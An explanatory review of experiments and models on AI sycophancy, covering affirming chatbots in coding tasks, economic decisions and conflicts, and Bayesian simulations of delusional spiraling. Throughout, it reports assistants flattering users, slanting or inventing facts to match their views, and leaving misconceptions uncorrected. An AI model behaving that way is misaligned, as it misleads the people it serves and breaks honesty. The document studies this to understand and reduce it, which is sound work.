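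The difference appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the conflict as well as in their ratings. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Like the facts in the political chats, they left out information that might have made the user less sure.

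### Mistakes that an assistant could have corrected

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied false beliefs in a practical task. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and another that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used an affirming chatbot for one and a correcting chatbot for the other.

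Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read the student's messages and passed any misconceptions it identified to the chatbot. The correcting chatbot had no further instructions and tended to point the misconceptions out, while the affirming chatbot was instructed to support the student's beliefs anyway. The study therefore compares the affirming chatbot with an unusually well-informed assistant, which could recognize mistakes that an ordinary one might miss.

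Before and after each chat, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues reversed the sign for false statements, so a positive score always meant a correct belief. For example, a student who rated a false statement 60 scored −60. The average across statements measures accuracy and confidence together.

This score improved significantly with the correcting chatbot but not with the affirming one. After adjustment for the students' starting scores and other differences, it was 21.6 points lower with the affirming chatbot than with the correcting one. That figure appears to apply to students who used AI less often; for frequent users, the gap estimated from the same model is only about 4 points. With 24 students, neither estimate is precise. The number of statements that students got right did not differ significantly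 between the chatbots, so the difference was mainly in how strongly they held their beliefs.

Bo and colleagues also separately analyzed the beliefs that were wrong at the start. The correcting chatbot significantly improved them, while the affirming one made no significant difference. The researchers describe this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions, but the result is better evidence that the affirming chatbot left mistakes uncorrected than that it made students surer of them.

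The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the affirming one, which left their mistakes in place. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar extent, but spent a larger share of their time following bad advice when using the affirming one. One student spent several turns trying to fix irrelevant code that the affirming chatbot had supplied, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots that related to agreeableness.

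Correction did not always work. One student told the correcting chatbot that a model was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). The chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, but the student kept the belief and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

The affirming chatbot also gave wrong answers. When Bo and colleagues tested both chatbots on questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge found the correcting one more accurate 68% of the time and the affirming one 23% of the time. The experiment therefore mixes the effects of agreement and bad information, which the number puzzle separated.

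*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how far certainty can move when people are unsure. Students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In the first experiment, 123 students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. After each discussion, the students answered the question again and learned whether they were right.

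For the fifth discussion, Jones and colleagues chose a question the student had been very unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of the rise in confidence would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time. But the model persuaded 79% of the students to adopt its answer, and it was no less persuasive when that answer was false.

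This is persuasion through disagreement, so it does not measure the effect of affirmation, but it suggests that initial confidence matters. The students' average confidence on the four earlier questions fell slightly, from 91% to 86%. An assistant that agrees with someone who is already 91% sure can raise their confidence by at most 9 percentage points.

In those earlier discussions, the model always argued for the false answer with one group of students, which meant agreeing with two mistakes they had made confidently. The first experiment's persuasion results cover only the discussions in which the model disagreed, so they don't show whether that agreement made the students any surer.

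### The range of effects

The table compares the main experiments. Its last column gives the status of the belief that the affirming assistant supported.

| Study | People | Affirming assistant compared with | Difference | Was the belief false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, people who never found the rule | 557 in the full study | Assistant giving disconfirming examples | 26 points out of 100 (1.02 SD) | Yes |
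| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 in three experiments | Chat about pets | 4 points out of 100 | Political opinion |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Default and accuracy-first assistants | Not significant | Policy opinion |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | 1,605 | Disapproving reply | 1.6 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale (about 0.9 to 1.3 SD) | Reddit users thought so |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | 800 | Disapproving assistant | 1.0 point on a seven-point scale (about 0.6 SD) | Unknown |
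| Bo and colleagues | 24 | Correcting assistant | Mistakes improved only with the correcting assistant | Yes |

The differences of 0.6 SD or more all come from comparisons with an assistant or reply that contradicted people, so they measure the difference between affirming and challenging users rather than the effect of affirmation alone. The best available estimates of that effect are the 4-point rise in political certainty and the rise of about 10 points among people with a wrong guess in the number puzzle. The second estimate may be too high because it lacks a comparison with people who worked without an assistant.

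One short conversation with an affirming assistant probably raises certainty by between no measurable amount and 10 points out of 100. For false beliefs, the only evidence for the upper end comes from a single abstract puzzle. None of the studies in the table had a no-chat control.

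## Does an ordinary assistant entrench people more than no assistant at all?

Answering this question requires comparing decisions people make with and without an AI assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in March 2026 with 1,510 US adults and about 10,000 conversations. The default assistant mostly gave people reasons to stick with their first inclination, yet on average their decisions moved away from it. People also became more confident that they had decided well. Most of the decisions had no correct answer, so only part of the study concerns beliefs that could be false.

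### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier economics project, which kept them from choosing tasks that favoured a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. Others depended on personal preference, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Each person completed ten tasks in random order, and most tasks had real money at stake.

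After reading a task, participants chose which of two options they were leaning towards, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount" in the giving task. In the no-chat control, they went straight to their decision. In the other two conditions, they first talked to a default or an affirming assistant, running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, for about three minutes, with four or five messages from each side. The affirming assistant, called "More Sycophantic" in the paper, had the default assistant's instructions plus a line telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone did at least three tasks in each condition, so the comparison is between the same people in different conditions.

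The default assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised in a conversation favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the affirming assistant. In each of the 30 tasks, the default assistant also agreed with users and flattered them on average.

### How the gap between opposing groups changed

If an assistant entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann labelled one direction in each task "up" and the other "down". In the giving task, "up" meant sending more. They defined divergence as the average choice of people who leaned up minus the average choice of people who leaned down, and then calculated how much a chat changed it:

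$$\Delta\text{Divergence} = (U_{\text{chat}} - D_{\text{chat}}) - (U_{\text{no chat}} - D_{\text{no chat}})$$

Here $U$ and $D$ are the average choices of the people who leaned up and the people who leaned down, measured in SDs of the choices made without a chat. A positive result means the chat pushed the two groups apart. Advice that moves everyone in the same direction, such as telling all users to give more, cancels out.

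Without a chat, the gap between people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down was 1.028 SD. After talking to the default assistant, the first group chose 0.113 SD lower and the second chose 0.103 SD higher, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth, to 0.812 SD.

The three tasks that offered only two options probably exaggerate the narrowing. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates is already at the end of the scale, so a chat can only move them towards the other group. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with certainty ratings, the narrowing fell to 0.141 SD, or about a sixth of the gap. In the other 27 tasks, they found no significant evidence that the ends of the scale caused the narrowing.

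The affirming assistant removed almost all of the narrowing but did not measurably widen the gap. The estimated change compared with no chat was −0.033 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.04. The effect of the extra affirmation, measured as the difference between the two assistants, was 0.18 SD. Comparing only the two assistants would not have shown that the default one moved people away from their first inclination, while the affirming one left them about where they would have been without a chat.

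The default assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change within a single task was often too small to distinguish from chance. The gap widened by a nearly significant amount in only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between types of task. On moral decisions, however, the estimated narrowing was only 0.07 SD and could have been zero, so the study offers little reassurance about them.

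Most specialists surveyed predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the assistant was sycophantic. Of these, 82% expected the gap to widen, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The survey had first asked them how sycophantic the assistant would be, which may have pushed their forecasts towards widening. Nearly three quarters of the few who expected narrowing thought more flattery would increase it, for instance by making people suspicious. The results from the affirming assistant contradict that explanation too.

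### Surer of the decision, but not of the first inclination

Conlon and Schwardmann asked people two questions about confidence, and the answers changed in different ways. The first was how certain they were that their decision was close to the best one for them. The second was how certain they were that the right answer lay on a particular side of a threshold, for example above $1.50. Comparing the second answer between people who leaned up and those who leaned down shows whether a chat made them surer of their original leanings.

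The table shows how each assistant changed the results compared with no chat, in SDs.

| Outcome | Default assistant | Affirming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence in opposite directions | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty of having decided well, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty of having decided well, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
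| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

People became surer of their decisions with either assistant, but with the default assistant they did not become surer of their original leaning. If anything, the gap in confidence narrowed slightly, though after adjustment for differences between people and tasks the change was −0.05 SD and no longer significant (p = 0.18).

With the affirming assistant, the gap in confidence widened by 0.12 SD, or about 15% of its size without a chat, and the result held after the same adjustment. An assistant told to affirm people therefore made them surer that their first inclination was right, even though it didn't move their choices any further in that direction.

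Some of the added certainty was warranted, because on the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who used the default assistant made errors 0.12 SD smaller than people who had no chat. We can't tell from these figures whether their calibration improved. The affirming assistant raised certainty on these tasks by about as much, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. After adjustment, its users' errors were only 0.04 SD smaller than those of people who had no chat, which could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two assistants was not significant either.

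On the other 23 tasks, the affirming assistant raised certainty significantly more than the default one did. These tasks have no correct answer, so there is no way to check whether its users decided better, but it gave them fewer facts and fewer opposing arguments.

People in the no-chat control group decided without three minutes of conversation, so the chat groups had more time to think, and that alone may have made them surer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that longer chats did not narrow the gap in choices more than shorter ones, but they did not report the same test for certainty.

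### Are other assistants more sycophantic, and do users want them to be?

The result would be less reassuring if the default assistant in the experiment was unusually restrained. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. A language model counted the supporting and opposing considerations in each reply.

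Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, and all were less sycophantic than its affirming one. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

This survey covers only the first reply to a short message about an economic decision. It does not test how the models behave when a user argues back for an hour, or when they have a memory profile of the user. Memory profiles raised rates of undue agreement in tests described earlier, so an ordinary product with a detailed profile of its user could behave more like the affirming assistant than these replies suggest.

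Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether users would reward companies for more sycophancy. After each chat, people rated its usefulness and enjoyability on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, the researchers acted on one of these choices. The affirming assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The share who wanted the same chatbot again was 1.5 percentage points lower, from about 65%, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that users want more affirmation than the default assistant already provides.

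By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people more likely to want to keep using a model. The comparison groups can explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming assistant with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann used a comparison assistant that already agreed with people most of the time. People may prefer agreement to criticism and still see no benefit in extra agreement.

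### Why slanted advice can bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the gap narrowed mainly because the assistant gave users information. Although 62% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, some of the other 38% may have been new to the user. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the assistant stated more facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them worst. These are correlations, so they could partly reflect what users chose to ask.

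The researchers propose a model in which users expect some flattery and correct for it, which would explain why the slant did not outweigh the information. Suppose two people are estimating the value of a used car. One thinks it is worth $12,000 and the other $8,000. The assistant's honest estimate is $10,000, but it shifts its answer by $1,000 towards each user's view, telling the first person $11,000 and the second $9,000. If both expect this shift, they can undo it and recover the honest estimate. If each then moves a fifth of the way towards that figure, they end up at $11,600 and $8,400, which narrows the gap between them from $4,000 to $3,200.

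In general, the model gives the change in the gap as

$$\Delta\text{Divergence} = w\,[\,2(\beta - \bar\beta) - G\,]$$

where $w$ is the weight people give to the advice, $\beta$ is the assistant's actual slant, $\bar\beta$ is the slant they expect and $G$ is the initial gap. In the example, the actual and expected slants are both $1,000, so the change is $0.2 \times (0 - 4{,}000)$, a narrowing of $800. When people expect exactly the slant they get, its size makes no difference. An assistant that is more sycophantic than they expect narrows the gap less, as the affirming assistant did.

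The model can also explain why people became surer of their decisions without becoming surer of their leanings. In the model, users treat the corrected advice as an extra measurement, which reduces their uncertainty whichever way it points. The person who drops from $12,000 to $11,600 can be surer of the new figure than of the old one.

However, the narrowing doesn't prove that people correct for flattery, because slanted advice can bring even users who take it at face value closer together, as long as it is less extreme than what they already think. If both people in the car example took the advice at face value, they would move to $11,800 and $8,200, and the gap would still shrink, to $3,600. It would stop shrinking only if the unexpected slant reached $2,000, half the initial gap.

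There is little direct evidence that people discount an assistant's flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how much flattery people expected. They point out that the gap narrowed less among people who seldom use AI, who may be less aware of its slant, but they may differ from frequent users in other ways. The experiments on personal conflicts also suggest that people don't fully discount flattery. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants in those experiments rated the sycophantic models as less biased, which would be unlikely if they had seen through the flattery.

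Knowing that a chatbot is flattering them may not fully protect people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models perfectly rational users in delusional spirals, long exchanges in which confidence in a false belief keeps growing. In the model, users who knew the chatbot's strategy spiralled less often, but a sycophantic chatbot could still raise their risk. The paper also cites two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. These findings are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because an assistant can bring people closer together on average while a small number become convinced of something false.

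### Do the results apply to beliefs people care about?

The participants had formed their leanings moments before the chat. Someone who has just decided to keep most of $3 has little to lose by changing their mind, but someone who has argued for years that a vaccine is dangerous may have friendships and a reputation tied to the belief. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gives some reason to think people with such beliefs would respond differently. Its 336 participants talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a political stance. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were more open to persuasion, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If so, the opposing 38% of an assistant's considerations might do little to weaken a strongly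 held belief, or might even strengthen it. But this finding was exploratory, and ordinary assistants, unlike these chatbots, are not designed to persuade.

The closest evidence on ordinary assistants and political opinions is the gun-control experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, where the default assistant did not make people significantly more extreme. Like Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the experiment found no entrenchment, but it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant makes political views more moderate.

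Payment may also have made people more receptive to opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, participants could earn $3 for getting it right, and those whose conversations ranked in the top half for engagement and staying on topic received another 25 cents. People who ask an assistant whether their theory about a historical event is correct usually aren't paid for accuracy. They may prefer to have the theory confirmed, and can end the chat or rephrase the question when the assistant disagrees.

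The chats were also short and separate, and the assistant had only the information people gave it about the current task, so affirmation could not build up over weeks. In 86% of the chats, the participant sent the suggested opening message unchanged, so the researchers mostly controlled how people presented their leaning. A committed user might describe the issue more one-sidedly and receive a more one-sided reply.

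Two other features of the design seem less important. Conlon and Schwardmann told the assistant that it was taking part in a study and asked it to keep its replies short. When they removed either of these instructions and generated new first replies, the share of supporting considerations fell from 64% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant would probably have been about as sycophantic without being told about the study or asked to be brief.

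On the tasks with a correct answer, which come closest to testing false beliefs, the default assistant narrowed the gap by about 0.18 SD and reduced errors. But these tasks were mostly calculations and estimates that people were making for the first time. The study shows that an ordinary assistant can help people correct a wrong first estimate, which is easier than correcting a misconception they have held for years.

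### Why confidence could rise in the number puzzle

In Batista and Griffiths's hidden-rule puzzle, people who used the default assistant became 5.4 points more confident on average, and most of them ended with a wrong rule. This conflicts less with Conlon and Schwardmann's results than it seems to, because both studies found that people became surer of their latest answer after talking to a default assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people did not become surer of their original leaning. The puzzle study had no no-chat control, so the assistant may not account for the whole rise.

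The assistants also provided different kinds of evidence. In the puzzle, people's only evidence came from the sequences they saw, and a sequence that fit a wrong guess gave them no reason to doubt it. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants already had a full description of the problem, and the assistant could explain how something worked or mention a drawback of their choice.

Discounting would also help less in the puzzle. A person who expects an assistant to add $1,000 to its estimate of a car's value can subtract $1,000 and learn something from the result. A person who knows that the assistant chose a number sequence because it fits their guess has no similar correction to make. They can only give the sequence little or no weight, which prevents false confidence but brings them no closer to the rule. Batista and Griffiths assume in their model that users don't discount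 the assistant's examples at all and treat them as a fair sample.

An ordinary assistant's effect on a user's confidence in a false belief may therefore depend on whether its replies include evidence against that belief. A user who asks about a tax bill will probably get the relevant rules along with any flattery. But someone who asks for examples supporting an obscure theory, and consults no other source, is in much the same position as the people in the puzzle.

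## How can agreement turn into certainty without new evidence?

In the number puzzle, people at least saw a new sequence each round. An assistant that only replies "Yes, exactly" gives the user nothing new to examine, yet the user may still feel surer. Whether they should depends on how often the assistant would have said the same thing to someone who was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

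$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{user is right})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{user is wrong})}$$

Suppose you are 50% sure of a claim, and a friend agrees with 80% of your correct claims and 40% of your mistaken ones. The friend is twice as likely to agree if you are right, so their agreement should raise your confidence to 67%. An assistant that agrees with 90% of claims, right or wrong, is equally likely to agree either way, so its agreement should leave you at 50%. People become more certain than they should when they treat the assistant's agreement like the friend's.

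### What makes people feel sure

Agreement from other people raises correctness, the sense that an attitude is valid. Prislin et al. (2012) argue in *Populism vs. elitism* that this happens because a shared attitude seems to reflect objective reality. People can therefore feel certain that they are right without having worked out exactly what they think. In their experiments separating correctness from clarity, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker also found that attitudes became harder to change as either increased.

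These experiments concerned agreement among people. An assistant's agreement would have the same effect only if users took it as a sign that others agree or as an expert's judgment.

There is some evidence that an opinion seems more common in a group after one member repeats it. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found this effect even when people knew that all the repetitions came from the same person. The researchers attribute it to how easily a familiar opinion comes to mind, rather than to conscious reasoning about why someone would repeat it. They measured how common the opinion seemed, so the link to greater certainty depends on the separate finding that agreement makes attitudes feel correct.

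People can also become surer of a conclusion by becoming surer of the thoughts that led to it. Petty, Briñol and Tormala call this *self-validation*. In *Revisiting Consumer Confidence*, a summary of this research, Tormala writes that confidence in a thought helps determine how much it affects other judgments. For example, someone might suspect that a historical document is a forgery because they noticed an odd date and an unusual signature. If an assistant praises their sharp eye, they may give both observations more weight, although neither has become better evidence.

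Self-validation should raise or lower a user's certainty depending on what they are thinking when they receive praise. If their main thought is "I might be wrong about this", praise for their judgment could make them trust that doubt and become less certain. This might help explain why, in the political experiments, validation without facts had little effect on how extreme people's opinions became. Those experiments did not measure people's confidence in their individual thoughts, so they cannot test this explanation.

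### When agreement comes from a single source

Four newspapers that each consult a different expert provide more evidence than four newspapers that all quote the same one. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people make this distinction. In the study, 240 people read invented articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. Another group read the same set, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

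Compared with people who read one article on each side, those who read articles citing four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident of growth on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who read four articles citing the same expert were 13 points more confident (0.61 SD). The 2-point difference between one expert and four was not significant. Most participants could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

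The people who read five articles might have learned more about the economy than those who read two, so Yousif and colleagues ran another experiment using student essays about a tax policy instead. Every essay in favour contained the same six facts in a different order. Four essays in favour that all cited the same source still raised confidence by 11 points compared with a single one.

Some participants may have thought that four writers would choose the same source only if it was a good one, which would be a reasonable inference. In a further experiment, half the participants did not rate independent sources as more believable. Among the half who did, confidence was higher than with no consensus by 14 points when one expert was repeated and by 20 points when there were four experts. The 6-point difference was not significant, but with only about 40 people per group, the experiment could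 easily have missed a tendency to partly discount the repeated expert.

People did discount repeated reports from a single source when the claim was easy to observe. In an experiment about whether a bear had appeared at a school, several independent witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles citing one witness raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Yousif and colleagues suggest that repetition misleads people most when a claim is hard to verify. If so, an assistant's repeated agreement should raise a user's confidence more in a theory about the economy than in a claim the user can easily check.

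An affirming assistant also differs from the four newspapers because its reply depends on what the user thinks. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) studied this kind of agreement. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy. On half the trials, they learned that the three estimates had been drawn at random from 100 estimates, and on the other half that the three were among those closest to their own.

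According to the excerpts in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, advice raised participants' confidence only when the advisers had been selected for agreement. Participants also bet on their answers more often in that condition, 58% compared with 42%. In a 2008 conference summary, Yaniv and colleagues report that people made more accurate judgments with independent opinions but were more confident with agreeing ones, even though they knew how the researchers had chosen the opinions.

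Suppose a food has 210 calories and a participant guesses 150. Advisers selected for agreement might say 140, 155 and 160, and averaging all four estimates gives 151. Random advisers might say 120, 230 and 290, for an average of 198. The second average is much more accurate, but the random advisers' disagreement makes the question look difficult. The researchers think this is why people undervalue independent opinions, while placing some trust in agreement that results from selection.

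For the same reason, asking an assistant three versions of a question may be less useful than it feels. If every version reveals what the user thinks, the user may learn little more from three matching answers than from one.

### A rational user who gets no closer to the truth

These experiments don't show whether people become too certain only because they reason badly. Batista and Griffiths argue that flawless reasoning would not prevent it. In their model, the user's only mistake is to assume that the assistant chooses its examples without regard to the user's opinion.

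Suppose a user is considering several possible explanations for something. Let $d_0$ be the evidence they already have and $p(h \mid d_0)$ their certainty in an explanation $h$. They tell the assistant one explanation, $h^*$, and receive an example, $d_1$. By Bayes' rule, their new certainty in each explanation is proportional to their old certainty multiplied by how likely that explanation made the example:

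$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$$

If the assistant draws examples from the real world, the user's certainty in the true explanation approaches 100% over many rounds, provided they are considering it, because that explanation makes such examples more likely than its rivals do. A sycophantic assistant instead draws examples from a world in which $h^*$ is true. The user revises their beliefs in the same way, but the examples now reflect what the user said.

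To see what happens on average, Batista and Griffiths add up the user's possible new beliefs, weighting each by how often it would occur:

$$\sum_{d_1} \underbrace{\frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)}}_{\text{new certainty in } h} \;\underbrace{\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)}_{\text{how often the assistant gives } d_1} = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The denominator of the fraction is how often the user expects to see $d_1$, given their beliefs. The last sum is how often the assistant provides it. These are equal because the assistant bases its examples on the user's beliefs, so they cancel, leaving $\sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$. The probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1, so this equals $p(h \mid d_0)$, the user's certainty before the chat.

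Suppose 100 users each think explanation A is 60% likely and explanation B is 40% likely. A is false and B is true. Sixty users suggest A to the assistant and forty suggest B. The assistant can give an example that favours either A or B. If A were true, 60% of examples would favour A, and if B were true, 40% would favour A.

| What users tell the assistant | Users | Receive an example favouring A | Receive an example favouring B |
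|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A (false) | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Explanation B (true) | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 48 |

The 52 users who see an example favouring A become 69% sure of A, and the other 48 drop to 50%, so average certainty in A stays at 60%. With an honest assistant, only 40 users would see an example favouring A, and the average would fall to 57.7%. This drop is a small step towards the truth, but it would recur in later rounds.

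As the rounds continue, each user's examples increasingly favour one explanation, until about 60 of the 100 users are almost certain of A and about 40 are almost certain of B. Average confidence in A remains 60%, but users who began with reasonable doubts are now nearly 100% sure of their answer. Their accuracy has not improved, and only 40% of them are right.

The average stays the same only if users voice their beliefs in proportion to how strongly they hold them. If all 100 users told the assistant which explanation they thought more likely, they would all name A, 60 would receive an example favouring it, and average certainty in A would rise to 61.5%. People probably tend to ask about the explanation they favour, so the model may understate how far a sycophantic assistant can move users away from the truth when that explanation is false.

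The model also helps explain how examples that fit the true rule could mislead people in the number puzzle. Far fewer sequences fit "increases by 2" than fit "all even numbers", so 8-10-12 would be a surprising coincidence if it were drawn at random from all even sequences. Someone who assumes a random draw therefore has good reason to favour the narrower rule. Their mistake is overlooking that the assistant chose the sequence to match their guess.

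### How affirmation can feed on itself

Batista and Griffiths's sycophantic assistant sometimes gives an example that counts against the user's view, as the 24 users who named A and received an example favouring B show. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model an assistant that looks for the most agreeable reply in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

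1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time, and otherwise says they are safe.
2. The assistant privately draws two relevant facts, such as a study finding no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a severe allergic reaction.
3. The assistant chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the assistant has to invent it.
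4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

The *sycophancy rate* is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The assistant has no goal of convincing anyone of any particular claim. If a user who fears vaccines says in one round that vaccines are probably safe, a sycophantic reply supports that view too.

In the simulation, each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. If the falsehood were true, the percentages would be reversed. A fact that supports the falsehood is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (60% divided by 40%), so each affirming reply multiplies a mistaken user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at 50%, their confidence depends on the number of net affirming replies, meaning those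 that support the false belief minus those that oppose it.

| Net affirming replies | Odds that the false belief is true | Certainty in the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The threshold represents the point where someone might act dangerously on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. Reaching it takes 12 net affirming replies, and each one makes the next more likely because a more confident user voices the belief more often, which gives the assistant more chances to support it. A user who is 50% sure voices the belief half the time, while one who is 84% sure voices it in about five rounds out of six.

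The same process can strengthen true beliefs. In ten sample conversations with an assistant that was sycophantic 80% of the time, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. Chance events in the first few rounds can determine which one a user comes to believe.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant, because only an unlucky run of misleading facts could cause one. The odds in the table imply a rate below 1%. Any sycophancy rate of 0.1 or more produced significantly more spirals. By the same arithmetic, about 31% of users would spiral if half the replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiralled, because the facts no longer influenced what they heard.

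The sycophantic replies could be false, so misinformation rather than affirmation might have caused the spirals. To check, Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic assistant at every rate above zero. Sycophantic falsehoods push users further in the direction they already lean, while random ones push them both ways.

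### Would honesty or a warning prevent spirals?

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to stop the assistant from inventing facts. It could still choose between the two true facts it had drawn, so in the vaccine example it could mention the allergic reaction and leave out the reassuring study. The second was to tell users about sycophancy. An informed user first considered every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then estimated the assistant's actual rate from its replies while also trying to work out whether vaccines are safe.

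| Assistant | User | Result compared with an impartial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unaware of sycophancy | More spirals at every rate from 0.1 |
| Only true facts | Unaware of sycophancy | More spirals from a rate of 0.1, but fewer than when the assistant may invent facts |
| May invent facts | Informed | More spirals at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| Only true facts | Informed | More spirals from a rate of 0.2 |

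The model's rules imply that about 15% of unaware users would spiral if every reply was sycophantic but true, compared with 50% when the assistant could invent facts. An honest assistant cannot support the falsehood when both of its facts favour the truth, which happens in 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, at least one fact favours the falsehood, so the assistant can present that fact to a mistaken user.

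Warnings helped in a different way. A user who noticed that an assistant agreed with everything learned to ignore it, and their confidence stayed near 50%. They avoided the false belief but did not discover the truth. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect, so spirals became less common once the rate of sycophancy was high enough for users to notice.

The remedies worked less well together than one might expect. Among informed users, an assistant limited to true facts caused more spirals than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that bias is harder to detect when the assistant selects among true facts, because it must then sometimes contradict the user and so seems more impartial.

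They correctly conclude that neither remedy eliminates the problem in their model, but the spirals that remain among informed users are rare. An informed user knows how the assistant might choose its replies, so their confidence is well calibrated on average across the sycophancy rates they consider possible. When such a user reaches 99% certainty, they are wrong at most about 1% of the time. Averaged over those rates, an assistant can therefore lead at most about one in 99 informed users into a spiral, though the share who spiral can be higher at some levels of sycophancy. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even small differences are statistically significant.

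Real users don't know exactly how an assistant selects its replies, as the simulation's informed user does, and they react to flattery in different ways. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical while others accepted or even welcomed it. A warning could therefore help real users much less than it does in the simulation.

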